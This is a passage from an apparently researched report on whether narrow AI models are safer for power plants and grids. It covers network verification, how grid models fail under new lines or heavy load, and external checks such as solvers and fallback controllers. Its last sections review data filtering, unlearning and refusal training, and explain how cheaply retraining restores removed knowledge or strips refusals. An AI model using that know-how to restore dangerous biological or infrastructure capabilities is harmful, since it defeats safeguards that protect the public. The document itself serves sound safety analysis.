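The remaining-life problem comes from Collins Aerospace and is similar to one a power plant would want solved for its pumps. One property requires the estimate to decrease when the readings for a part get worse. Another requires it to stay within an expected range when the inputs are within given ranges. Slides by Cofer (2023) describe work with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in which Collins proposed using formal methods to meet some certification objectives for this kind of network.

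Verification tools have been applied to VGG16, which is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, so size alone doesn't rule out an attempt. But for VGG16 the tools only check, one picture at a time, whether the label would stay the same if some of the pixels changed. A proof for one picture doesn't cover any other picture, and it doesn't show that the original label was correct. The ACAS Xu and Giraud proofs cover a range of operating conditions, which is much more useful to a plant operator.

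The transformers are more relevant to language models, which use the same basic design. Ordinary transformers are so hard to verify that the team that proposed these had to cut them down to two or three layers and replace one standard component. The smaller transformers label only about 60% of test pictures correctly, and even for these, the test allows each colour value in a picture to change by only one step on the usual 0–255 scale.

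A successful run of one of these tools is also weaker than a proof on paper, because most verification methods assume exact arithmetic while a real network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that results in borderline cases can change with the details of the computation. An engineer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the plant needs.

The verification tool may also contain errors. Competition organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If a tool reports a violation, they can check it by running the network on the offending input. They have no such direct check when a tool reports that a property holds, so they deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give 10 for a right one. One entry, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds after a search finds no violation, and its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".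 Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write the runner-up, vibecheck, over two months. A regulator would need to know which tool produced a verdict and how far to trust it.

### Why language models are out of reach

Some of the difficulty comes from the models' size. Gemma 4 31B, the general model that Hwang and colleagues adapted for the reactor operators' exam, has about 225 times as many weights as VGG16 and more than 400,000 times as many as either of the small vision transformers. The language model that Ontario Power Generation trained on one textbook is far smaller than Gemma, but it still has twelve layers.

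It is also hard to define a range of allowed text inputs that matches what people care about. For a picture, the range can be defined naturally as, for example, every version whose colour values are all within one step of the original. But in an instruction to plant staff, changing one word from "open" to "close" reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording can leave it intact. The competition does include a sentence classifier, but that network has only 4,000 weights and receives 30 numbers. Another program has to turn the sentence into those numbers, and a proof about the classifier doesn't cover that program.

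The biggest obstacle to proof, even with fast enough computers, is that nobody has a formula for checking maintenance advice in ordinary English. Anyone can check a proposed set of voltages for the power grid by putting them into the physical equations, but there are no such equations for checking the answer when a technician asks whether it is safe to isolate a cooling pump while the standby pump is under repair. Engineers can formalise some partial requirements, such as that an answer must cite a document in the plant's archive, but an answer can meet them and still be dangerous.

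All of this holds whether the training text is broad or narrow. A language model trained only on nuclear documents takes the same kind of input as ChatGPT and lacks the same formula.

### Narrow, or just small?

The evidence more directly supports the view that a model is easier to verify when its network is small and someone can write down the requirement it must meet. The argument for narrow models assumes that having few skills is what makes verification easier. The aircraft and grid networks have all three properties, so their success can't show which ones made them easier to verify. Models that have only some of these properties are more informative.

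Ontario Power Generation's textbook model is about as narrow as a language model can be, yet no one could prove any useful property of it today. The reactor controller that Lee and colleagues made from a small general model writes commands for control rods, so it is easy to state a requirement, such as never ordering a rod beyond its permitted travel. But the controller has 360 million weights, more than twice as many as VGG16 and about 5,000 times as many as the small vision transformers. Current tools probably can't prove such a property for a language model of that size, even though its job is narrow.

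Restricting a model's inputs can sometimes make it possible to prove a property even when the network is large. Suppose an operator puts a general model behind a form that allows only 10,000 different requests. If the model's weights are frozen and the same request always produces the same answer, the operator can run all 10,000 and check each result. That would prove the property for every allowed request without any analysis of the network. The method works equally well for narrow and general models, as long as a program or a person can judge every answer. Most useful jobs have more possible inputs than this, and continuous sensor readings have far too many to test one by one.

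The comparison by Giraud and colleagues is more damaging to the simple argument. Their two voltage networks for the 793-bus grid had the same job, data and size, yet the proved ceiling for generators was about 800 times lower for one of them because it was trained with proof in mind. A seller who trained a narrow model in the ordinary way might be unable to prove anything useful about it. In an online debate, *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, one participant argues that AI developers in general need to design systems so that their safety can be formally verified. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding research with this aim, and its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes a future in which control systems for physical equipment carry quantitative guarantees.

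Narrowness still helps, though indirectly. A network with one job can be small, and predicting voltages or temperatures is a job that usually has known limits. An operator who wants a proof will almost always need a narrow model. But a narrow model doesn't guarantee a proof, so the label "domain-specific" is a poor guide. A buyer would learn more by asking what property the seller has proved, over what range of inputs, and with which tool.

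### Proofs about ordinary code

Formal verification has advanced much faster for conventional software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Such work used to take experts years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software for crashes by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs.

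According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project converted each of those tests into a formal specification, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure. The proof for one compiled program of 18,000 instructions was about 600,000 lines long. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading structured documents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantees apply to 239 entry points in the libraries, and to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

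People don't have to read all 180 million lines to trust them. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a small program, the proof checker, goes through every step and rejects an invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the AI makes mistakes while writing one. This is a firmer basis for trust than the verdict of a typical network verifier, which requires the user to trust the whole tool. Google DeepMind used the same approach for the software behind the messaging service Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of checked proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people do have to trust. Those lines state what the software should do and how the processor behaves.

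The specification is now the weak point. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right requirements and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the Anthropic project supports their view. "The program doesn't crash" is a requirement for almost any software, but a program can meet it and still give wrong answers.

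These proofs therefore cover the software around an AI model but not the model itself. A model's weights are data that a conventional program loads and multiplies. Claude or a similar system might prove that this program never corrupts its memory and multiplies correctly. A pump classifier running on it could still label a failing pump "healthy", because the error would be in the weights. Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't supply the missing formula for a correct answer from a language model.

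The surrounding software still matters a great deal for safety, whether the model is narrow or general. An operator can put a small conventional program between the model and the equipment to check each command at runtime. If the program is meant to pass only valve settings between 20% and 60%, engineers can prove that it does so whatever the model sends. But the program would still pass a setting of 40% when the valve should be at 25%.

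## What happens when a narrow model meets conditions it was not trained on?

A proof about a neural network holds only for the range of inputs that engineers chose, and power grids often move outside that range. Utilities build lines, demand reaches new peaks, and storms take out several lines at once. Developers of grid foundation models hope to cope with this by training one surrogate on many grids. *LUMINA* (2026), by Li, Memon and colleagues, uses "grid foundation model" for a model that supports zero-shot transfer, meaning it works on a grid it was not trained on.

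In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested three published domain models (GENCO, LUMINA and GridSFM) under such changes.

### Power flow and the DC shortcut

A power flow calculation uses generator output and customer demand to find the voltage at every bus and the flow on every line. Optimal power flow, the problem Giraud and colleagues' networks solved, also finds the cheapest generator settings.

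The voltage at a bus has a magnitude v and an angle θ, which describes its timing relative to the other buses. If a line has reactance x (its opposition to alternating current) and negligible resistance, the power it carries from bus i to bus k is

P = (v_i · v_k / x) · sin(θ_i − θ_k).

Conventional solvers handle a whole grid of these equations by making a guess and correcting it repeatedly. The DC approximation, which in spite of its name is a shortcut for alternating-current grids, sets every v to its nominal value of 1 and replaces the sine with the angle itself:

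P = (θ_i − θ_k) / x.

For a line with x = 0.1 and an angle difference of 0.2 radians, the shortcut gives 2 and the full formula gives 1.99. At 0.8 radians they give 8 and 7.17, so the shortcut becomes less accurate as lines carry more power. It also doesn't calculate voltage magnitudes or reactive power, the part of the flow that does no net work but generators have to supply to hold voltages up. Jolotia and Pareek use the shortcut as their baseline because a learned model should at least beat a method that needs no training.

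### What the developers report

GENCO comes from IBM Research, several universities and the research institute of the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec. *GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's smallest version calculates power flow 28 to 29 times faster than a standard solver on grids of 2,000 and 10,000 buses. The team also trained a larger version on cases with at most two components out of service and tested it with up to 20 out. Its typical error was 2.85 times lower than the DC approximation's with one component out and still 1.5 times lower with 20 out.

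These errors are mismatches in the power balance. Generation minus demand at a bus must equal the power that leaves along its lines. If a model's voltages imply that 52 MW leaves a bus where generation exceeds demand by 50 MW, the mismatch is 2 MW. On a 118-bus test grid that GENCO was not trained on, the average mismatch was 11.07 MW, against 2.30 MW for the DC approximation. Fine-tuning on 1,000 solved cases from that grid reduced it to 1.93 MW, and 10,000 cases reduced it to 0.27 MW. Puech and colleagues call zero-shot use an open problem and report that on one benchmark GENCO's average mismatch was under 1% of the average power at a bus, but its worst mismatches were often several times that average power.

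The GENCO experiment most useful to an operator uses Hydro-Québec's own grid, reduced to about 1,200 buses, with snapshots from the control system taken every half hour through 2024. The researchers first trained GENCO on 200,000 simulated cases for this grid. On further simulated cases, its average mismatch was 1.1 MW, compared with 2.89 MW for the DC approximation. It did poorly on real snapshots until they fine-tuned it on 15,000 of them, which brought its mismatch to 3.36 MW, slightly worse than the DC approximation's 2.90 MW. A version trained on the real snapshots alone had a mismatch of 21.1 MW, so the simulated data clearly helped. Since all the snapshots came from one year, the test doesn't cover later changes to the grid. GENCO does, however, supply the voltages and reactive power that the DC approximation leaves out.

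LUMINA, from Argonne National Laboratory and two universities, and GridSFM, from Microsoft and university researchers, both predict optimal power flow. In *LUMINA*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2026) found that penalising broken physical limits during training cut violations on unseen grids about tenfold in most tests. They found that the remaining errors tended to be larger at buses with many connections, and they recommend combining such models with "domain-specific safety checks". GridSFM has 15 million weights and was trained on 54 grids. In *GridSFM*, Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report an average error of 2.45% in generation cost for new operating conditions on those same grids.

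### A new line

Jolotia and Pareek started with grids the models had been trained on. They removed up to five lines or added one, kept demand the same, and calculated the correct answers with conventional solvers.

The version of GENCO fine-tuned on the 118-bus grid made larger errors near changes to the grid, as much as 5.5 times their normal level after outages and 20 times after a line was added. These errors stayed below the DC approximation's in every case. GENCO's error on the altered grid stopped falling at 10,000 fine-tuning cases, although its error on the original grid kept falling up to 250,000. LUMINA's errors in generator output grew up to 3.5 times after four lines went out, and reached the DC approximation's level after a heavily loaded line was added.

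In GridSFM's results for a 2,000-bus grid, adding a short, heavily loaded line raised the average amount by which nearby generators exceeded their reactive-power limits from 23% to 482% of their permitted range. The error in total generation cost stayed at 1.1%. A utility that judged the model by cost, as Bhan and colleagues do in their main accuracy figure, would have missed the larger violations.

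Jolotia and Pareek explain that a new line is harder than an outage because it takes the grid outside the range of the training data. Suppose two identical lines connect a power station to a city, and each has a susceptance (the inverse of reactance) of 10. Under the DC approximation, the angle difference equals the power sent divided by the total susceptance. The training data contain the intact grid, with a total of 20, and the grid with one line out, with a total of 10. A third line makes the total 30. Sending 2 units of power then needs an angle difference of 0.067 radians, but every training example with that much power had 0.1 or 0.2, so the network has to extrapolate.

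In a full grid, the susceptances form a matrix B, and the angles are θ = B⁻¹p, where p lists the net power at each bus. For any set of angles, an outage can only lower θᵀBθ or leave it unchanged. The same is true of any weighted average of the intact grid and its outages. A new line raises θᵀBθ for some angles, so no such average can produce the new matrix, however many outages the developers simulate. Jolotia and Pareek say that the argument is only indicative for the full equations, and it doesn't predict how large the errors will be. But it does show that even a long list of simulated outages leaves out the ordinary event of a utility building a new line.

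They also lengthened some existing lines on paper, which imitates wrong entries in a utility's database or long links between regions. Fine-tuned GENCO was 7.6 times more accurate than the DC approximation at the original lengths, about equal to it at five times the length, and less than half as accurate at ten times. LUMINA was five times more accurate than the DC approximation at the original lengths and 1.8 times less accurate at six times the length. Jin and colleagues describe lines with electrical parameters as part of LUMINA's input, but Jolotia and Pareek report that the model they tested doesn't receive them, so its answer stayed the same when the correct answer changed. GridSFM does receive them, and its errors in generator output never exceeded the DC approximation's. A tenfold error in a line's length is extreme, but the contrast between LUMINA and GridSFM suggests that a buyer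 should ask which facts about the grid a model takes as input.

### Heavier load and unfamiliar grids

As demand on a grid rises, voltages fall slowly at first and then steeply, until the equations have no solution and the voltage collapses. In a textbook case of one generator feeding one load through one line, raising demand from zero to half the maximum lowers the voltage by about 3%, while the last 5% before the maximum lowers it by about 10 percentage points. A model that has seen only moderate demand tends to predict that the slow decline will continue.

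On the 118-bus grid, GENCO followed the true voltage within its training range, but by the loading limit its errors had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000. On a 2,000-bus grid with a limit at 1.31 times normal demand, LUMINA's errors grew from 0.4 times the DC approximation's to 16 times as demand rose. From 90% of the limit upwards, a conventional power flow calculation using LUMINA's settings never found a solution. GridSFM stayed more accurate than the DC approximation up to the limit. Its training data reached 1.20 times normal demand and LUMINA's only 1.01 times, which probably explains much of the difference.

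Beyond the limit there is no right answer, but GridSFM still produced generator settings. At 110% of the limit, the power flow calculation failed for 40% of these settings. It found a solution for the other 60%, but the generators broke their reactive-power limits by an average of 67% of their range. Jolotia and Pareek call this silent failure. A conventional solver reports when it cannot find a solution, whereas these models return normal-looking numbers with no estimate of their error. Puech and colleagues present the same trait as a strength when GENCO estimates the state of a grid from patchy measurements, because it gives an answer where the standard method fails. In their simulations those answers were only about 11% less accurate than the rest, though an operator would still want to know which ones they were.

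Jolotia and Pareek also tested the models on grids they had not been trained on. They judged how unfamiliar each grid was by comparing five properties with those of the training grids: the number of buses, the ratio of resistance to reactance, the number of loops per bus, the depth of the network, and a measure of how strongly small changes in power change the voltage angles. Without fine-tuning, GENCO was worse than the DC approximation on every grid, even one from its training set. GridSFM still worked on grids slightly outside its training range, but its error on the least familiar grid was ten times that of the DC approximation.

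LUMINA's result is the hardest to reconcile with the case for narrow models. The model was five times more accurate than the DC approximation on a training grid, but on another grid whose five properties all lay within its training range, its error was 17 times the DC approximation's. Only 22% of its answers led to a power flow solution. This is one grid, so it is little evidence of how often such failures occur. But two grids can match on all five properties and still have very different matrices B⁻¹, and the whole matrix determines how power is converted into angles. Knowing a model's training data is supposed to let engineers state its operating envelope. They can do that for total demand with one number, but nobody has yet found a short list of numbers that works for the shape of a network.

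More varied training may help less than developers hope. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) trained networks on grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them on a 500-bus grid. Training on several grids did not close the accuracy gap, and randomly removing lines and generators during training made performance worse.

None of these studies compares the narrow models with a general one, so they don't show that broader training would have helped. A general language model would probably do the same job best by running a conventional solver, which works on a new grid because it uses that grid's equations.

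### A language model at the control rods

Lee and colleagues built a reactor controller by adapting SmolLM2, a small general model. They first published the study in December 2025 and later revised it. The model receives a starting power and a target power, and writes six numbers that set the position, timing and speed of two banks of control rods. The rods lower the reactor's power when they move into the core. A simulator called KOMODO then calculates the resulting power.

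Lee and colleagues trained three versions on different amounts of simulated data and ran each 2,000 times. The table gives the share of runs that ended close to the target power.

| Training scenarios | Within 1% | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

A conventional controller with six settings for different kinds of manoeuvre got 75.8% of runs within 5%. Lee and colleagues say that more advanced conventional controllers would do better, and leave that comparison for later work. They did not compare the model with a network trained from scratch, so the study can't show whether SmolLM2's general training helped.

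In the best version, 2.6% of runs missed by more than 5%, and the paper puts the 99th percentile error at 7.22%, so its statement elsewhere that the largest error was under 2% cannot be right. Nearly all of these misses came from commands that moved both rod banks at once. Only 23 of 75 such commands got within 5%, while every other type of command succeeded every time. A plant could therefore remove almost all the large errors seen in these tests by using a ten-line program to reject simultaneous moves.

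The tests cover only familiar conditions. Every run started with the rods in the same positions and the reactor in its normal state, and consisted of a single command. The model received no feedback on the command's effect, so it could not correct it. It also reached over 94% success in a second simulator, PyRK, but only after training for that simulator. This shows that the method can be reused, but not that a trained controller can handle unfamiliar conditions. The 2,000 runs give some statistical confidence in the model under normal conditions, but no number of normal runs would show how it responds to a stuck rod or a faulty sensor. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose the model as one component among several layers of protection.

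### Checks outside the model

If those layers work, an operator does not need a model that is always right. Puech and colleagues suggest such a design for GENCO, in which the model evaluates every scenario, a program calculates the mismatches and looks for broken limits, and a conventional solver recalculates the doubtful cases. The program's check takes little compute because it doesn't have to solve the equations.

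The check would catch many of the failures above, but not all. When Jolotia and Pareek lengthened the lines, LUMINA's errors in generator output grew while its mismatch stayed at 136 MW, so no limit on mismatch could have rejected the bad answers without also rejecting the good ones. The check also depends on the utility's description of the grid. If that description lacks a new line, the model and the checking program will both calculate for the wrong network.

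**An exact solver** gives stronger protection. It starts from the model's prediction and corrects it until all the equations hold, so the model can only affect how long this takes. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) shows why the predictions need this step. After GridSFM was fine-tuned on 100 cases from an artificial Texas grid, its typical cost was within 0.44% of the optimum, but 24.1% of its predictions overloaded a line. On an artificial South Carolina grid, every prediction from every version of the model overloaded a line.

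Kemabonta and colleagues then measured how much faster the solver ran when it started from the predictions instead of its usual starting point. A speedup below 1 means the solver took longer with the predictions.

| The solver starts from | Speed-up, South Carolina (500 buses) | Speed-up, Texas (2,000 buses) |
|---|---|---|
| GridSFM without fine-tuning | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| GridSFM fine-tuned on 1,000 cases | 1.55 | 1.12 |
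| The DC approximation | 1.48 | 1.17 |
| The solver's own final answer | 1.49 | 1.17 |

Whenever the solver finished from both starting points, it reached the same cost, so a bad prediction wasted time but did not worsen the result. But the gains were small, and the DC approximation provided nearly the same benefit without training. The figures also leave out GridSFM's prediction time. For Texas, a prediction took about 1.3 seconds on the ordinary processor used in the study, while the better start saved the solver about one second.

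Bhan and colleagues report larger gains, measured in solver steps rather than seconds. After they fine-tuned GridSFM on 100 solved cases using their own method, it cut the number of steps by a factor of 7.6 on a 2,000-bus Texas grid and 3.3 on a 10,000-bus grid. Without fine-tuning, none of the 100 test cases on the larger grid converged. An operator who needs a new plan within minutes would therefore need to be ready to restart the solver in the ordinary way.

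Solvers also need checking. One of the three that Kemabonta and colleagues used reported success on 494 of the 500 South Carolina cases, but by their measure, 98.8% of its solutions exceeded a line's rating.

**Projection** replaces the model's answer with the nearest one that satisfies all the physical limits. For a single generator, this means clamping its output to the permitted range. For a whole grid, it means finding the point closest to the prediction that satisfies every equation and limit, which is easier than finding the cheapest plan. On the 10,000-bus grid, fine-tuned GridSFM with projection solved 90% of cases within 45 steps, compared with 295 for the full problem from an ordinary start, and the resulting plans cost 0.57% more than the optimum.

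Bhan and colleagues prove that projection finds a unique nearest answer if the prediction is close enough to the best plan. An operator can't know in advance how close is enough, because that depends on properties of the best plan, which are still unknown. The permitted region can also consist of separate pieces. If a setting may lie between 0 and 1 or between 3 and 4, and the best value is 0.9, projection moves a prediction of 2.1 to 3, which is permitted but far from the best. Something similar happened with a simpler network on a 6,470-bus grid, where projection always found a permitted plan but typically one that cost 33% too much. This is a good trade for safety, because the error makes the plan more expensive instead of physically unworkable.

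**A simple fallback controller** suits equipment that moves continuously. In this design, which control engineers call the simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the plant, and a monitor switches to a simple, proven controller before the plant reaches a state from which the simple one could not recover. Suppose a tank must never fill above 100 cm, the water can rise by at most 2 cm a second, and the fallback needs 5 seconds to close the inlet. The level could rise 10 cm in that time, so the monitor has to switch at 90 cm or lower. The tank then stays within its limit whatever the complex controller does, provided the figures are right and the monitor can always take over.

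The difficult part is finding a safe fallback. Operators can shut down a reactor, although they still have to cool it. Shutting down a grid is not a safe fallback, because cutting off the supply is what operators are trying to prevent. A grid needs another working plan, such as one a conventional solver has already checked, but that plan can go out of date as demand changes.

**Human approval** is the weakest of these checks when the output is a long list of numbers. Nobody can spot one wrong voltage among 2,000 by eye, and a reviewer who saw GridSFM's cost error of 1.1% would have been reassured while nearby generators were far outside their limits. A person can do more with a tool, and Lee and colleagues envisage operators who ask the model for several rod commands, run them in a simulator and choose one. The simulator is then the real check, and its value depends on how well it matches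 the plant.

All four kinds of protection work as well for a general model as for a narrow one. A solver accepts starting voltages from any source, projection needs only a set of numbers, and a simplex monitor can supervise any controller. A narrow model is still faster, which matters when a utility has thousands of cases to calculate. It also makes one extra check easier, since engineers who know that the training data stopped at 1.2 times normal demand can switch the model off above that level. But an operator who can run a strong external check gains little extra safety against bad commands by using a narrow model.

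### Where no cheap check exists

The external checks work because testing a proposed power flow is much easier than finding one. Some other tasks are harder to check. Jin and colleagues note that optimal power flow is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A program can quickly confirm that a plan respects the limits, but not that it is the cheapest. Choosing a more expensive plan than necessary costs money but is unlikely to damage equipment.

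More seriously, GridSFM could not reliably tell whether a safe plan existed. Kemabonta and colleagues examined the score it gives for whether a case has a solution. Two conventional solvers had failed on 12 of the 500 South Carolina cases. Without fine-tuning, GridSFM flagged all 500 as having no solution. After fine-tuning on 10 cases, it flagged 10 of those 12, but also 311 of the other 488. After fine-tuning on 100 or 1,000 cases, it flagged none. An operator would have to run a conventional solver to check whether a case has a solution, and even a solver's failure doesn't prove that there is none.

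Screening for combinations of failures is harder still, because a grid with 3,000 lines and generators has about 4.5 million possible pairs of failures and 4.5 billion possible triples. A program can check each scenario that a model has evaluated, but it can't quickly confirm that the model was right to dismiss all the others. *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (Christianson, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes checking every combination as intractable even for small numbers of failures. It instead uses a network with a special mathematical form, whose reliability can be measured by solving a manageable optimisation problem. Training adjusts the network's weights so that it never passes a dangerous case as safe, though it may still raise false alarms. This is a real advantage for a narrow model, since nobody can give a general language model that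 form. But GENCO, LUMINA and GridSFM are just as narrow and have no guarantee against missing dangerous cases.

Forecasts about equipment have no equations to check against. If a model trained only on pump data predicts that a bearing will last another 30 days, no solver can confirm it today. A second model can give a different forecast, but if both were trained on the same records, they may make the same error. Engineers can compare the sensor readings with the training range, but LUMINA's failure on a seemingly familiar grid suggests that this will catch only some unfamiliar conditions, so the dependable check is to inspect the bearing.

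## Does leaving knowledge out of training keep a capability out?

The grid models failed on new lines and unfamiliar networks because their training data had gaps. Developers can also leave gaps on purpose, to keep a model from learning something dangerous. A domain model is an extreme case, because it is trained on only one sector's data. GridSFM, for example, can't explain how to grow a virus, because it was trained only on grids and its outputs are numbers.

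Capabilities are harder to keep out of language models, because even a model meant for one plant is usually trained first on text about many subjects. Most research on keeping them out concerns biology and medicine, because AI developers worry about biological weapons. The methods would work the same way for other subjects, though the measured results could differ.

### Never learned, removed or refused

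Developers have three ways to stop a language model from giving dangerous help. They can leave the relevant text out of pretraining, so the model never learns it (data filtering). They can train on everything, then adjust the weights to suppress some of the knowledge (unlearning). Or they can leave the knowledge in place and train the model to refuse certain requests, often adding a separate program that blocks dangerous questions and answers.

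Refusal can work reasonably well while the operator controls the model. But someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the blocking program and train it further until it stops refusing. This takes little effort because the knowledge is still in the weights.

Unlearning goes deeper but has a similar weakness. A common method called RMU trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces near-random internal signals, while other text produces the same signals as before. The model then does badly on that subject, but much of the information seems to stay in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which retraining recovered more than 88% of what leading methods had supposedly removed. The paper also reports that fine-tuning on an unrelated task can undo unlearning by accident, which would be hard to explain if the information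 were gone. Retraining also weakens the newer method in *BLADE* (2026). An operator who fine-tuned an unlearned model on maintenance logs might bring back the removed knowledge without noticing, much as unwanted skills returned in the small networks that Michaud and colleagues pruned.

### How developers filter training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a complete filter for removing a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, mostly advanced virology and laboratory methods, from training data. They used a language model to compile a list of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers on these topics. The filter keeps documents that contain fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, and discards the rest. For the last stage of training, they also tried a gentler version, in which a small classifier checks the flagged documents and restores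 the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

A word list flags a lot of harmless text. In one test, just over a third of the documents were ones the list was meant to catch. It flagged 98% of them, but only 44% of all the documents it flagged were real targets. Targets are much rarer in ordinary web text, so the share of false alarms there was probably higher. The filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.

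Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about hydroponic farming mentions food poisoning in one sentence, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, but a token filter hides only the medical words. In the stronger version, the training program replaces each of these tokens with a placeholder and never trains the model to predict it. Rathi and Radford used the method to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

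Both methods depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added labelling errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this removed more harmless text. That loss affected larger models less because they learned more from the remaining text.

### How much a filtered model loses

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The table gives the models' scores on the unwanted subject, where guessing would score 25%, and their average on four general tests.

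| Training data | Unwanted subject, multiple choice | Unwanted subject, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Gentler filter in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when they weren't given answer options. Their multiple-choice scores stayed above chance, perhaps because some questions give away the answer, although O'Brien and colleagues had removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. This lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance and preserved the model's useful skills.

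Rathi and Radford express the loss as a "compute slowdown", which measures how little training an unfiltered model needs to match a filtered model's error on medical text. For models with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token filtering and about 30-fold for document filtering. If the full training run cost $1 million, about $140 of unfiltered training would match the token-filtered model's medical skill, and about $33,000 would match the document-filtered model's. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine.

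In a third study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained narrow models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on protein sequences alone. They left viral proteins out of the training data for some versions, then had each model rank mutations by their effect. The score is the correlation between a model's ranking and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the unfiltered version's score on viral proteins by 0.196 and the filtered version's by only 0.071. On other proteins, both versions gained about 0.23.

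Filtering therefore made more difference in larger models. Rathi and Radford found the same for language models, as did Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which tested models with up to 5 billion weights. Larger models learn more from specialised text, so they lose more when developers remove it. However, all of these models are much smaller than Kimi-K2.6, which has a trillion weights. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

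### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Someone with a filtered model's weights and suitable data can train it on the knowledge that was left out. Most earlier safeguards failed within a few hundred steps of retraining, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models substantially resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Further training on unrelated text also did not give these models the missing knowledge, though it quickly disabled safeguards added after training.

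O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack would cost about $50 in processor time. The contract that covered all the project's pretraining was worth $476,000.

Their own protein models were also cheap to restore. At 3 billion weights, recovering the performance lost to filtering cost $47–79 in processor time. That took three to six times as much computing as at 650 million weights, so the cost rises with model size, but from a very low level.

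The most recent of these studies, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), removed medicine from language models of up to a billion weights. At the largest size, 100,000 tokens of retraining, about the length of a novel, were enough to undo document filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi then added one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. This raised the figure to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many, but they describe both amounts as small.

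In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) filtered biology out of the Wikipedia data used to train a small model. Undoing the filter's effect took 85–92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million to undo unlearning with RMU.

| Study | What the filter removed | Weights | Retraining needed to match an unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens |
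| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | 85–92 million tokens |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | Substantial resistance in tests of up to 305 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Under 1.4 billion tokens |

Some of this spread arises because the studies define recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi count a model as recovered once it predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does. A model can probably reach that point quickly by picking up the style of such papers, without learning many facts. O'Brien and colleagues test whether the model can answer questions. The protein models work with a different kind of data. Nobody could use these figures to predict how long a filter would last on a particular plant's model.

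The 7,000-fold slowdown measures effectiveness, or how little the model knows when its developer releases it, while the $80 repair cost measures durability, or how hard it is to restore the missing knowledge, so the two are compatible. An attacker does not have to repeat the pretraining, because the model already has its general skills and lacks only one subject. Rathi and Radford measured both quantities on the same models, and the advantages in durability were much smaller than the slowdowns might suggest. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

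An attacker also needs suitable data, which can cost far more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues report that the data and tests in their field cost more than $200,000 to make. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, though they say nobody knows how good the data would have to be. Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of data out of their estimate. In infrastructure, that cost would vary a lot. An outsider might struggle to collect good documents about one utility's control systems, while an employee might already have them.

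### When the missing facts are in the prompt

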